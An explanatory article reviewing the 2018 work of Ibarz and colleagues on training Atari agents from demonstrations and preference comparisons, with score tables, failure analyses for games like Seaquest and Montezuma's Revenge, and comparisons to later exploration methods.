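The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, illustrates the problem with CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the episode ends when the pole falls. Any constant positive reward will teach the agent to balance, because it can collect more reward only by keeping the episode going. A reward model therefore only has to get the sign of the reward right. For this reason, the library by default does not allow reward-learning algorithms to be trained on tasks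 whose episodes vary in length.

The arbitrary constant in the learned reward makes this worse. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine whether the average reward is positive or negative. If episodes could end early, whether the agent tried to survive or die quickly would depend on that sign. In one endless episode, adding a constant to every reward changes the value of all actions by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

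Ibarz and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues before them, therefore withhold both signals. The game still restarts when it is over, but the agent sees only a change of screen within one continuous episode. To make losing undesirable, the synthetic oracle subtracts a penalty from any clip in which a game ends, except in Pong. The agent never receives the penalty directly, so it has to learn from the comparisons, through the reward model, that such moments are bad. The 2017 instructions to human annotators had a similar effect, since they described any clip in which the agent dies as "definitely bad".

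The replacement was imperfect. In Seaquest, the submarine must surface for air or the player loses a life. The agents never learned to surface, which kept their scores low in every version of the experiment. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the penalty was too small because an agent that stayed down could use the extra time to shoot more enemies, which made up for what it lost when the game ended.

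### How demonstrations reach the policy and the reward model

In every experiment with demonstrations, the demonstrations train the policy directly. As in the original 2017 DQfD, they stay in the replay buffer and the margin loss applies to them until the end of training, regardless of how good the reward model is. The margin is 1 instead of the original 0.8, and the multi-step loss covers three steps instead of ten.

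This use of the recordings was fragile. At one point, the black patch over the score was in a slightly different position in the recordings than in the live game. The mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues tried to make the agent more robust with added noise and stronger regularisation, but every attempt hurt performance.

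The reward model, by contrast, is not normally trained on demonstrations and benefits from them only indirectly, through the more varied clips. Automatic labels let it learn from demonstrations directly. After the program has picked 500 pairs of clips from the initial trajectories, it matches each of the 1,000 clips with a randomly chosen demonstration clip and records the demonstration as the preferred clip, with no extra work for the annotator.

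These labels contain information that the score does not. In Montezuma's Revenge, most 25-step clips contain no points, so the synthetic oracle would call a typical pair a tie. The automatic label marks the expert's clip as better, and the reward model learns to predict more reward for the kinds of screen the expert visits. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to generative adversarial imitation learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in which a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for resembling the expert. They found that automatic labels helped most in the hard-exploration games.

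The automatic labels are based on the assumption that the expert always plays better than the agent. This is reasonable when the agent has only just begun to copy the expert, but it may stop being true later. The program creates no more automatic labels after the initial trajectories, so on the full schedule their share of the annotation buffer falls from two thirds when the main loop begins to 13 percent by the end.

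### Ideas that did not work

Ibarz and colleagues also list changes that they tried and abandoned:

- **Distributional Q-learning.** This predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of their average, and one version should have made the agent less sensitive to the scale of the reward. They could not get training to stabilise.
- **Weight sharing.** The policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the same screens, so sharing their early layers seemed natural. Both sharing weights and copying them from the policy to the reward model destabilised training.
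- **Borrowed vision.** Starting the reward model with layers from a network trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games.
- **Unlabelled screens.** A semi-supervised technique, which also learns from observations that nobody has judged, brought little improvement and made training less stable.
- **Comparing demonstrations with each other.** Asking the annotator to judge pairs of expert clips was meant to show the reward model more of the game. It made no difference to performance.

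They also tried phasing out the margin loss during training, which helped in Enduro but hurt in games where the demonstrations were essential.

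## How well did the combined method play?

The 2018 agents trained on demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels beat the demonstrator's best score in three of the nine games: Pong, Enduro and, narrowly, Breakout. In the other six, their scores ranged from less than 1 percent to 72 percent of the demonstrator's average.

### The experiments

Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups on each game:

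- imitation alone, in which the policy copies the demonstrations and receives no other feedback;
- preferences alone, which is the 2017 method with deep Q-learning in place of the original learning algorithm;
- demonstrations and preferences;
- demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels, called the full method below.

The researchers tested the three set-ups that use preferences on all four labelling schedules, which ranged from 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons. Training lasted 50 million agent steps, and each score is an average over three runs. The synthetic oracle answered the comparisons in most experiments. Human annotators answered them in one further set, which used demonstrations without automatic labels.

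Three runs is a small sample for a game like Breakout, where results varied widely. The score depends on whether the agent discovers that it can dig a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it, which the demonstrator never did.

### Scores on the nine games

The table gives the full method's scores on the full labelling schedule. The last column shows DQfD's scores when Hester and colleagues trained it on the same recordings with the game's own reward.

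| Game | Demonstrator's average | Full method | DQfD with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

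The last two columns are not strictly comparable. Hester and colleagues reported each agent's best stretch of three million steps, which makes DQfD look better, while the 2018 scores come from the end of training. The two versions of DQfD also used different settings, including the length of pre-training. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little.

The full method reached 79 percent of the true-reward score in Beamrider and between 62 and 65 percent in Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. It reached only a third in Hero, about a quarter in Breakout and 4 percent in Seaquest.

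In Pong and Private Eye, the agent did better with the learned reward. The automatic labels are a plausible reason in Private Eye, since the game itself rarely awards points. The Pong result is harder to explain because the demonstrator usually lost, and the recordings seem to have held back the 2017 agent. That agent scored 10.7 with them, while a similar agent scored 16.7 without them. The 2018 agent used the same recordings and still won almost every point.

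The score of 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge is only 9 percent of the demonstrator's average, but it compares well with the scores of later agents that learned from the true reward. One such agent, from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored 2,863 after 200 million frames, the same amount of play as 50 million agent steps. In Private Eye it averaged 64,145, with a spread of about 21,000 between runs, so the combined method's 2018 score of 52,000 is within its range. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado found that humans still did at least as well in both games as any agent they compared.

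### Why the agents failed at Seaquest

The full method's worst result was in Seaquest, where it scored 500 compared with the demonstrator's 74,374. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy vessels, and picks up divers while the oxygen runs down. According to *Graying the black box* (2016), an analysis of what deep Q-learning agents learn, surfacing with six divers earns a bonus. A player who surfaces with one to five divers gets an oxygen refill but no bonus, and a player who surfaces with none loses a life. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, but rescuing divers earns points only after the sixth.

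The 2018 agents never learned to surface. One reason, as noted earlier, is that the oracle's penalty for losing a game was too small.

The second reason Ibarz and colleagues give is that any comparison shows only which clip is better, not by how much. If one clip earns 10 points, the oracle gives the same answer whether the other earns 11 or 100. To learn that the bonus for six divers is worth far more than a few kills, the reward model needs pairs of clips that link the two through intermediate amounts, but an agent that never surfaces doesn't produce any clips of the bonus.

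In Seaquest, too, the effect of the demonstrations depended on the reward. With the true reward, they raised the score from about 1,900 to 12,400 in the 2017 experiments. With the learned reward, agents trained on preferences alone scored about 1,000, and the full method scored half that. The demonstrations show the expert bringing divers to the surface, but this may not help Q-learning much if the reward model does not predict a large reward when the divers arrive.

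A better reward model would not have solved the whole problem, because DQfD reached only a sixth of the demonstrator's score even with the true reward. The agent in *Graying the black box* learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, but it never collected more than two divers. The delay before the bonus was an obstacle, as was the cap on large rewards during training. Later agents overcame these difficulties. The one in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* scored 577,162 with the same amount of play as the 2018 agents.

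### Was it better than imitation?

Ibarz and colleagues report in their abstract that their method beat imitation in seven of nine games. But in the results section, they report that it did so in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and that in six games the advantage held in every condition.

The counts of seven and eight refer to different amounts of feedback. Ibarz and colleagues link the seven to "about 1000 comparisons" in their discussion, which is the smallest schedule. A game can count towards the eight even if the advantage does not hold on every schedule. Private Eye is an exception for demonstrations and preferences without automatic labels, a set-up in which the comparisons badly damaged the imitated policy. With automatic labels, the agent scored 52,000, more than the 43,048 that Hester and colleagues obtained from imitation alone.

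Imitation was a weak competitor in several of these games. *Agent57* (2020) reports random-play scores of 364 in Beamrider and −20.7 in Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21. The 2017 imitation agent scored 366 in Beamrider and −20.4 in Pong, so another agent only had to play slightly better than chance to beat it in these two games.

The comparison is more informative in games where the imitation agent had learned something. The full method scored about six times as much as the 2017 imitation agent in Hero, five times as much in Montezuma's Revenge and nearly three times as much in Q*bert. In those games, the agent started from a partly competent policy, and reinforcement learning on the learned reward improved it substantially.

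### Was it superhuman?

The abstract also reports "strictly superhuman performance on 2 games", Pong and Enduro. "Superhuman" here means better than the one expert game tester who recorded the demonstrations. The tester's skill varied between games, with an average score of −8 in Pong, which is a losing score, and 641 in Enduro.

A second point of comparison is the set of average human scores that Atari researchers commonly use, which *Agent57* lists:

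| Game | Full method | Demonstrator's best | Average human in *Agent57* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 19,844 | 16,927 |
| Breakout | 85 | 79 | 30.5 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 803 | 860.5 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 99,320 | 30,826 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 34,900 | 4,753 |
| Pong | 19 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 74,456 | 69,571 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 99,450 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 101,120 | 42,055 |

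The claim for Pong and Enduro holds on both measures. Breakout also qualifies, because the agent's average of 85 is above the demonstrator's best score of 79. For this reason, Brown and colleagues, who used these results as a baseline for their own method, counted three games. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain why they left Breakout out, but six points is a small margin given how much its results varied between runs.

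The agent outscored the average human in five games, including Hero and Q*bert, where it did not outscore the demonstrator. Its margin over the average human in Q*bert was only 4 percent. The demonstrator achieved more than six times the average human's score in that game, so the agent was far behind the demonstrator.

### How much depended on the learning algorithm

Christiano and colleagues had already trained agents on six of the nine games using preferences alone. They used A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm that directly adjusts the probability of each action. In their version, 16 copies of the game ran in parallel. The 2018 preference-only agents used deep Q-learning (DQN) instead. Ibarz and colleagues list the scores together:

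| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | DQN, 3,400 | A3C, 5,500 | A3C, 3,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither A3C nor DQN is better overall. In Enduro, where the player earns points by overtaking other cars, DQN learned to play well from comparisons alone, while A3C scored nothing. Christiano and colleagues explain that a car driven at random rarely passes another, so A3C struggles in this game even with the true reward.

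In Beamrider, however, A3C scored 10,000 using only comparisons, while the full method scored 4,100 using both comparisons and demonstrations. This difference is larger than any gain from the demonstrations. DQfD scored 5,170 with demonstrations and the true reward. In Q*bert, A3C came close to the full method's score of 14,000 with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations. The demonstrations in Q*bert may therefore have partly compensated for a weakness of deep Q-learning.

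The two sets of experiments differed in more than the learning algorithm. The 2017 system used three reward models instead of one and trained them on only the latest 3,000 answers. The scores are also noisy. In Beamrider and Q*bert, DQN did worse with 6,800 comparisons than with 3,400, although more feedback should not lower the score.

The six games in the DQN column also test the main conclusion of Ibarz and colleagues, that combining both kinds of feedback works better than using either alone. The full method beat preferences alone in Beamrider and Q*bert, matched them in Pong and did worse in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. The demonstrator's weak play partly caused the worse results in Breakout and Enduro. The evidence for combining the two comes mainly from Q*bert and the three hard-exploration games, where the demonstrations took the agent to places it would not have found on its own.

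### How much human time demonstrations saved

According to Ibarz and colleagues, adding demonstrations typically halves the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The recorded demonstrations last 37 minutes on average across the nine games, and about 20 minutes for Montezuma's Revenge, whereas the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours.

On Q*bert, an agent trained with demonstrations and only 1,133 comparisons outscored one trained on 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. It required 2.9 hours of human time, 1.4 for the demonstrations and 1.5 for the comparisons, while the other agent required nine.

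The comparison across all nine games uses normalised scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is the best result any set-up achieved in that game. With 3,400 comparisons, the full method scored higher in its worst game than preferences alone scored in the median game with 6,800. The full method took about five hours of human time, including the recordings, while preferences alone took about nine. Normalised scores don't show absolute performance, because the best set-up in Seaquest scores 1 even though every set-up played that game badly.

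The saving in human time differs greatly from game to game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences alone made no progress on any schedule, so the hours needed to reach the same performance can't be compared. Pong needed very little synthetic feedback in any set-up, which made the 20 minutes of recordings unnecessary. In Enduro, the demonstrations took time to record and lowered the score. "Typically halves" is a reasonable summary of the pooled results, but someone training an agent on a new task could not rely on it.

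More comparisons also helped most in the games that needed demonstrations. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert, scores rose with additional comparisons when the agent started from demonstrations. Without demonstrations, extra comparisons did not improve scores in Hero. The two kinds of human effort were therefore not simply interchangeable, since comparisons were more useful when the agent had already learned from demonstrations.

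These hours are estimates, because the oracle gave most of the answers instantly. Human answers may be less useful than the oracle's. Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback often worked about as well as 40 percent fewer oracle answers. At that rate, nine hours of human annotation would be equivalent to about 4,100 oracle comparisons. The estimates also leave out the time the demonstrator spent practicing to become an expert.

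One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether people's time would be better spent recording more demonstrations than comparing clips. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this directly, but they trained agents on smaller sets of demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. More demonstrations from the same expert would therefore probably have added little.

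### Did the oracle leak the true reward?

The same reviewer's more basic objection was that the agent might simply be recovering the game score from the oracle's answers, which are based on that score. This would undermine the claim that the method works on tasks without a reward. In that case, the reviewer argued, the method should be compared with DQfD with access to the true reward.

The published paper includes that comparison, and the last column of the first table comes from it. Ibarz and colleagues accept that the oracle makes the true reward indirectly available, but note that the oracle's comparisons cover less than 1 percent of the agent's steps. They argue that a fair test would give DQfD the reward on only 1 percent of its steps. They expect DQfD would perform very poorly under that restriction, but they report no results for such a test.

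A full schedule of 6,800 answers does contain little information, less than 1.5 kilobytes. But the proposed test would put DQfD at a disadvantage, because DQfD has no reward model to estimate the reward on the other 99 percent of steps. A fairer control would train one reward model on the exact scores of the same clips and compare it with one trained on the oracle's choices.

Christiano and colleagues ran a similar test in 2017, without demonstrations. On the Atari games, the two kinds of reward model often led to quite different results, but neither was consistently better. The oracle's choices were therefore roughly as useful as the scores for training an agent. This supports the reviewer's suspicion that the answers contain much of the information the score would have provided, at least for the clips they cover. However, the test put the exact scores at a disadvantage because the researchers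 capped the rewards, which removed most of the information about their size.

The leak would matter less if people gave the same answers as the oracle, because then using the oracle would only save human labor. In the 2018 experiments, agents trained with human annotators scored about the same as those trained with the oracle in most games and higher in Beamrider, but clearly lower in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

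## What did demonstrations add in games that are hard to explore?

Demonstrations led the agent to parts of the game it did not find on its own, so its clips were worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress, however many comparisons they received.

### Why comparisons fail when no clip scores

The synthetic oracle prefers the clip that earns more points. Suppose that 1 percent of the agent's clips contain a reward, always of the same size. A random pair is informative about scoring only if exactly one of its clips contains the reward, and the probability of that is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 percent. About 10 of the first 500 pairs would then be informative. The program holds back 37 percent of the answers for validation, which leaves about six of those pairs for training. If no clip contains a reward, all 500 pairs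 are ties, and more comparisons of the same kind of play don't help.

In Montezuma's Revenge, random play produces almost nothing but ties. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. The chances of these five parts multiply, so if each had a one in ten chance of happening at random, the whole sequence would have a chance of one in 100,000. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The first 500 pairs cover 25,000 steps, so the chance that any of them would show a reward is only about 5 percent. Even the full schedule covers only 340,000 steps.

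The reward model also learns very little from ties. The cross-entropy loss for a tie is lowest, at ln 2 or about 0.693, when the model gives each clip a probability of one half. A model that predicts the same reward for every screen reaches this minimum on every tie. In the 1 percent example, its average loss over all pairs would be 0.693, compared with about 0.680 for a perfect model, so learning what earns points barely lowers the loss. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and the loss in both games stayed fairly close to its lowest possible value. In games like these, a close fit to the labels is weak evidence that the model has learned the task.

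The oracle can still prefer one clip in some pairs where the agent earns no points, because it subtracts a penalty when a game ends and Private Eye deducts points when the player hits an obstacle. But these preferences only teach the agent what to avoid. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) point out in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* that a player loses nothing by standing still in either game. An agent that has learned only to avoid penalties may therefore have no reason to move.

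A human annotator could in principle break the ties by preferring clips in which the agent heads towards the key. Ibarz and colleagues thought this might give people an advantage over the oracle in hard-exploration games. Their annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, but the resulting rewards led the agent to repeat fruitless behaviour. A demonstration gives more consistent guidance because it shows the whole route.

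### Results in four games

An agent that imitates the expert, even badly, produces more useful clips than one that starts without demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, pure imitation earned a few hundred points in 2017, so the imitator's clips sometimes show a reward, and an annotator can prefer those clips to ones without a reward.

Demonstrations had the clearest effect in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where training on preferences alone achieved nothing. A better reward model would not have changed this. Hester and colleagues trained their agent on the exact score, and without demonstrations it still earned almost nothing in either game.

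**Hero** is hard to explore, but the 2017 agent still reached about 22,000 points without demonstrations when it was trained on the true score. With preferences alone, extra comparisons did not raise the score, which suggests that the comparisons kept covering the same limited range of play.

**Q\*bert** is different because an agent can find its rewards without help. With the true score, the 2017 agents scored about the same with demonstrations (21,793) as without them (20,694). With a learned reward, however, agents given demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons scored higher than agents given 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The demonstrations probably helped because a competent player's clips cover more of the game, so each comparison gives the reward model more information. They can't have helped mainly by leading the agent to its first points.

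The agents also needed the demonstrations after the initial imitation, because each new room presents the same exploration problem. This is probably why phasing out the margin loss lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

### How many demonstrations were enough?

A fifth of the recordings, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement. The table shows how little time that takes and how many comparisons an annotator could make in the same time, at 750 per hour.

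| Game | Episodes | All recordings, minutes | Average episode, minutes | Comparisons in the time of one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 5 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 91 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 19.9 | 4.0 | 50 |
| Private Eye | 5 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 30 |
| Q*bert | 5 | 83.9 | 16.8 | 210 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, an annotator could make about 50 comparisons in the four minutes it takes to record one episode. If 1 percent of clips contained a reward, only one of those comparisons would be informative, so making a first recording is clearly a better use of the time.

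One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether annotators should spend all their time on demonstrations, and the answer to that is less clear. A few more episodes from the same expert would probably add little. But in the nine hours needed for the full schedule of comparisons, annotators could record about 27 times as much play in Montezuma's Revenge, and these experiments don't show what effect that would have. Salimans and Chen argue that an agent needs many different demonstrations before it can generalise from imitation, so a much larger collection might well produce a better imitator.

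Demonstrating a game and comparing clips also require different people. The demonstrator scored about seven times as much as an average human in Montezuma's Revenge, and contractors who can judge short clips could not necessarily play that well. When the expert's time is scarce, it makes sense for the expert to record one or two demonstrations and for other people to make the comparisons afterwards.

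### Automatic labels and the exception of Private Eye

Automatic labels improved results in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but made no significant difference in most of the other games.

The 1 percent example shows why demonstrations help when rewards are rare. Only about 10 of the annotator's first 500 answers give any information about scoring. The automatic labels add 1,000 pairs, each with one clip marked as better.

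In Private Eye, these labels determined whether preference feedback helped or hurt. The player drives a detective's car through city streets and woods, catches thieves, and returns stolen items to the right buildings within three minutes. Hosu and Rebedea explain that the largest reward comes from delivering a final thief to the police, which the player can do only after returning all the stolen items. Some places look identical, and items may be far from where they belong.

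Imitation works fairly well in this game, and in 2017 reinforcement learning did no better, even with the true reward. The distance between rewards helps explain why. Lintunen and Machado estimate that a player needs about 600 correct decisions to obtain the gun, an important item in the case. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 600 steps away keeps 0.2 percent of its value. The first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 decisions, so its reward keeps about half. Imitation does not depend on the distance to the next reward, because the recording shows the right action at every step.

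Ibarz and colleagues do not explain why ordinary comparisons damaged the imitated policy in Private Eye, but their procedure suggests a cause. A reward model trained mostly on ties should predict nearly the same reward everywhere, with small accidental differences. The program then rescales the model's outputs to a standard deviation of 0.05, which can enlarge those differences to the size of normal rewards. If the agent finds a spot where the model predicts an extra 0.05 at every step, staying there is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 in the long run. That is five times the margin of 1 that favours the expert's actions, and the margin loss applies only to recorded screens. The misleading rewards could therefore determine what the agent does once it leaves the expert's exact route.

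Automatic labels would counteract this by making the learned reward agree with the demonstrations. Screens along the expert's route would earn a higher predicted reward, so the agent wouldn't have to wait 600 steps for a signal.

### Sensitivity to small differences

Dependence on demonstrations also made the agents fragile. As described earlier, in the games that relied most on demonstrations, the agent scored zero when the black patch hiding the score was in a slightly different place in the demonstrations than in the live game. The difference let the network tell the two apart, so what it learned from one did not have to carry over to the other. The same difference could also undermine the automatic labels, because a reward model could predict them from the patch's position without learning anything about good play.

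The accident exposed a general limitation of DQfD. Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, note that the algorithm assumes there is no "domain gap", meaning that the demonstrator's screen and the agent's match in colour, resolution and other visual details. It also needs a record of the expert's actions. These requirements rule out most existing footage of people playing, even for a popular game.

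### Rewards at checkpoints of a video

Aytar and colleagues removed both requirements by using the demonstration as a source of rewards. For each game, they first trained a neural network on three YouTube videos to estimate how far apart in time two frames were and to match frames with sounds from the soundtrack. Through these tasks, the network learned a representation of the screen that depended on events in the game and was largely unaffected by differences in colour or size between videos.

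They then used this network to turn one video into a series of checkpoints, one every 16 frames, or about one per second. The agent earned a reward of 0.5 whenever its screen was similar enough to one of the next two checkpoints, so it had to reach them roughly in order. This replaced a distant reward with many small ones along the expert's route.

Aytar and colleagues trained their agent without the game score, and it reached 37,233 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 98,213 in Private Eye, about twelve times and nearly twice the scores of the 2018 combined method. The comparison is not controlled, since they used a different learning algorithm with 100 parallel actors and gave the agent a measure of how close it was to the next checkpoints. Still, the results show that a few recordings can support much better play than the combined method achieved.

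The checkpoints reward the agent for following one person's route, even if the user wants a different one. Aytar and colleagues' agent improved the timing of its jumps but still followed the expert's path. With comparisons, an annotator can ask for something that no recording shows.

### Restarting from positions in a demonstration

Demonstrations can also provide starting positions for training. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 positions from a human's play in each of two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and began each training episode from one of them. Some of these positions were close enough to a reward for random actions to find it. In tests that also started from human positions, the agent scored 379 in Montezuma's Revenge, where random play scored 177, and 1,264 in Private Eye, where random play scored −41. They also mixed 5.5 hours of recorded human play into ordinary Q-learning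 for Montezuma's Revenge, which raised the score only to 218.

Salimans and Chen made the idea far more effective by choosing the order of the starting positions. Their agent begins near the end of a single demonstration. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, it might start one jump away from the key. When at least 20 percent of its attempts match the demonstrator's score from that point, the program moves the start a little earlier. The agent has already learned the rest of the route, so it only has to discover a few new actions at a time.

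A simple test problem shows how much this shortens the search. An agent walks along a cliff and must choose the correct one of two actions at each of N positions, or it falls and starts again. Random search takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward at the end, while working backwards takes on the order of N². For N = 20, that is roughly a million steps compared with 400.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the trained agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the 71,500 in its only demonstration. Training took about 50 billion game frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The agent's average score fell to about 10,000 when the game sometimes repeated its previous action. The method worked much less well in Pitfall and Gravitar. It needs a simulator that can restore any saved position and a game score to tell whether the agent has matched the expert.

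### Searching without a human demonstration

*Go-Explore* (2019) replaced the human recordings with ones found by a program. The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouping screens that look alike when reduced to a coarse image. It repeatedly picks a promising place, returns there, and explores with random actions. If it finds a new place or a better way to reach an old one, it updates the archive. Because it returns before it explores, random actions don't disrupt the difficult part of the route it has already found.

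The best routes then serve as demonstrations for a version of Salimans and Chen's backward training. In Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), *First return, then explore*, the resulting agents averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 95,756 in Private Eye when tested under conditions that included randomly repeated actions. The program normally returns to a saved position by restoring it. A second version trained a policy to travel back without restoring positions, but this takes more steps. That version also relied on information about the player's location in the tests on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

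Mhammedi and Cohan got their higher scores in 2026 with a related search that also relies on restoring positions. They note that arbitrary resets are readily available in simulation but often impractical on physical machines. In their experiments, training a reliable policy from the discovered routes took far more computation than finding the routes.

The table compares what these approaches require:

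| Approach | Human input | Access to the game | True score used in training? | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method of Ibarz and colleagues | Recordings with actions, plus comparisons | Ordinary play | Only through the oracle's answers | 3,000 | 52,000 |
| Checkpoint rewards of Aytar and colleagues | Gameplay videos | Ordinary play | No | 37,233 | 98,213 |
| Backward restarts of Salimans and Chen | One recording with saved positions | Restoring positions | Yes | 74,500 | Not reported |
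| Go-Explore, as tested by Ecoffet and colleagues | None | Restoring positions | Yes | 43,791 | 95,756 |

Only the first two approaches apply unchanged to a task without a score. Backward restarts and Go-Explore solve the exploration problem but require a reward that someone has already specified.

### Exploration bonuses in preference learning

Researchers have also tried to get agents trained on preferences to explore without demonstrations. For example, Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE rewards the agent for visiting varied states before anyone compares clips. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses the same kind of pre-training for simulated flight because an untrained reward model gives the policy no guidance.

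A bonus can also continue during training. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liang, Shu and colleagues trained three reward models on the same comparisons and gave the agent extra reward where their predictions disagreed. Disagreement suggests that the annotator has so far given little feedback on that behaviour. In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the bonus raised the success rate from 80 to 100 percent with 10,000 comparisons. In a door-unlocking task, the rate rose from 66 to 80 percent, but this gain is less certain because results varied widely across the five runs. *SENIOR* (2025) directs the bonus towards unfamiliar states that people are likely to prefer, and *UBP2* (2026) uses uncertainty to explore without recordings or pre-trained models.

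These bonuses save the expert's time, but the robot experiments are an easier test than Montezuma's Revenge. In Liang and colleagues' tasks, the simulated teacher compares clips using a detailed hand-written reward, so it can often pick the better clip before the robot completes the task. A demonstration also shows the agent where to find places it has never seen, whereas a novelty bonus, as Aytar and colleagues point out, encourages it to revisit places that still seem unfamiliar but often gives little guidance on finding new ones.

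## When do demonstrations hold an agent back?

Demonstrations can hold an agent back once it could play better than the person who recorded them. In the 2018 experiments, this happened most clearly in Enduro. Automatic labels, which rank the expert's clips above the agent's, had a similar effect in Breakout.

### Enduro and Breakout

In Enduro, agents trained on comparisons alone outscored the full method, which also uses demonstrations, by 1,600 to 1,200. Ibarz and colleagues note that this was the only game in which the agents outplayed the expert in every condition. More comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations.

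A weak demonstrator does not always do this much harm. The expert usually lost at Pong, but the recordings did not lower the agents' score.

In Breakout, training on the automatic labels makes the reward model give higher rewards to whatever distinguishes the expert's screens. None of those screens shows the ball behind the wall, because the expert never dug a tunnel. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the lower scores with automatic labels to this gap in the recordings, though the variation between runs makes the evidence weaker than in Enduro.

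### Why the effect persists

Poor demonstrations can hold an agent back throughout training because the margin loss keeps pushing the estimated value of the expert's action 1 above that of every alternative. The agent could outgrow them if they shaped only the start of training.

A simplified example shows how strong this push is. Suppose that on one recorded screen the expert steers right, but steering left is worth 0.6 more, and that training covers both actions equally often. The Bellman loss penalises the squared error in each value, while the margin loss favours the expert's action with constant force. The two balance when the network overrates steering right by 0.5 and underrates steering left by 0.5. Steering right then comes out 0.4 ahead, so the agent keeps copying the mistake. An alternative must be worth at least 1 more than the expert's action for the agent to choose it here,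 which is a large gap when the learned rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.05.

The replay scheme also samples demonstrations disproportionately often. Ibarz and colleagues gave them a priority bonus of 3, compared with 1 in the original DQfD. The Enduro recordings make up 4 percent of a full buffer, but if every transition had a prediction error of 0.1, they would make up about 19 percent of each training batch.

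Two NIPS reviewers questioned this design. One asked why expert transitions always stay in the buffer when the expert might play badly. The other described a case much like Enduro, in which the annotator's preferences could lead to a very good policy but the demonstrations keep pulling the agent away from it.

### Phasing out the margin loss

When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the margin loss, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This suggests that no single schedule suits every game. In Enduro, the learned reward was good enough to guide the agent without the demonstrations, but in the other two games the agent still needed them.

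A designer can check the score to see whether the demonstrations are holding the agent back. If the task has no score, an annotator could compare recent clips of the agent with clips from the demonstrations. A consistent preference for the agent's play would be a reason to reduce the imitation.

### Imitating only where the expert is better

A schedule also treats every recorded action alike, although an expert may play one part of a game well and another badly. In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025) set the strength of imitation separately for each recorded action. They observe that DQfD has no way to handle suboptimal demonstrations.

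Their method, SPReD, trains ten Q-networks and compares two values on each recorded screen: that of the demonstrator's action and that of the action the current policy would take. One version weights imitation by the probability that the demonstrator's action is better:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{Q}_{\text{demo}} - \bar{Q}_{\text{policy}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{demo}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{policy}}^2}}\right)$$

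Each Q̄ is the average of the ten networks' estimates, each σ is the spread of those estimates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2.0 for the demonstrator's action and 1.5 for the policy's, with spreads of 0.3 and 0.4, the weight is Φ(1) = 0.84. If the average for the policy's action later rises to 2.5 and both spreads shrink to 0.1, the weight is close to zero. The agent then stops copying the demonstrator's action but can keep copying others.

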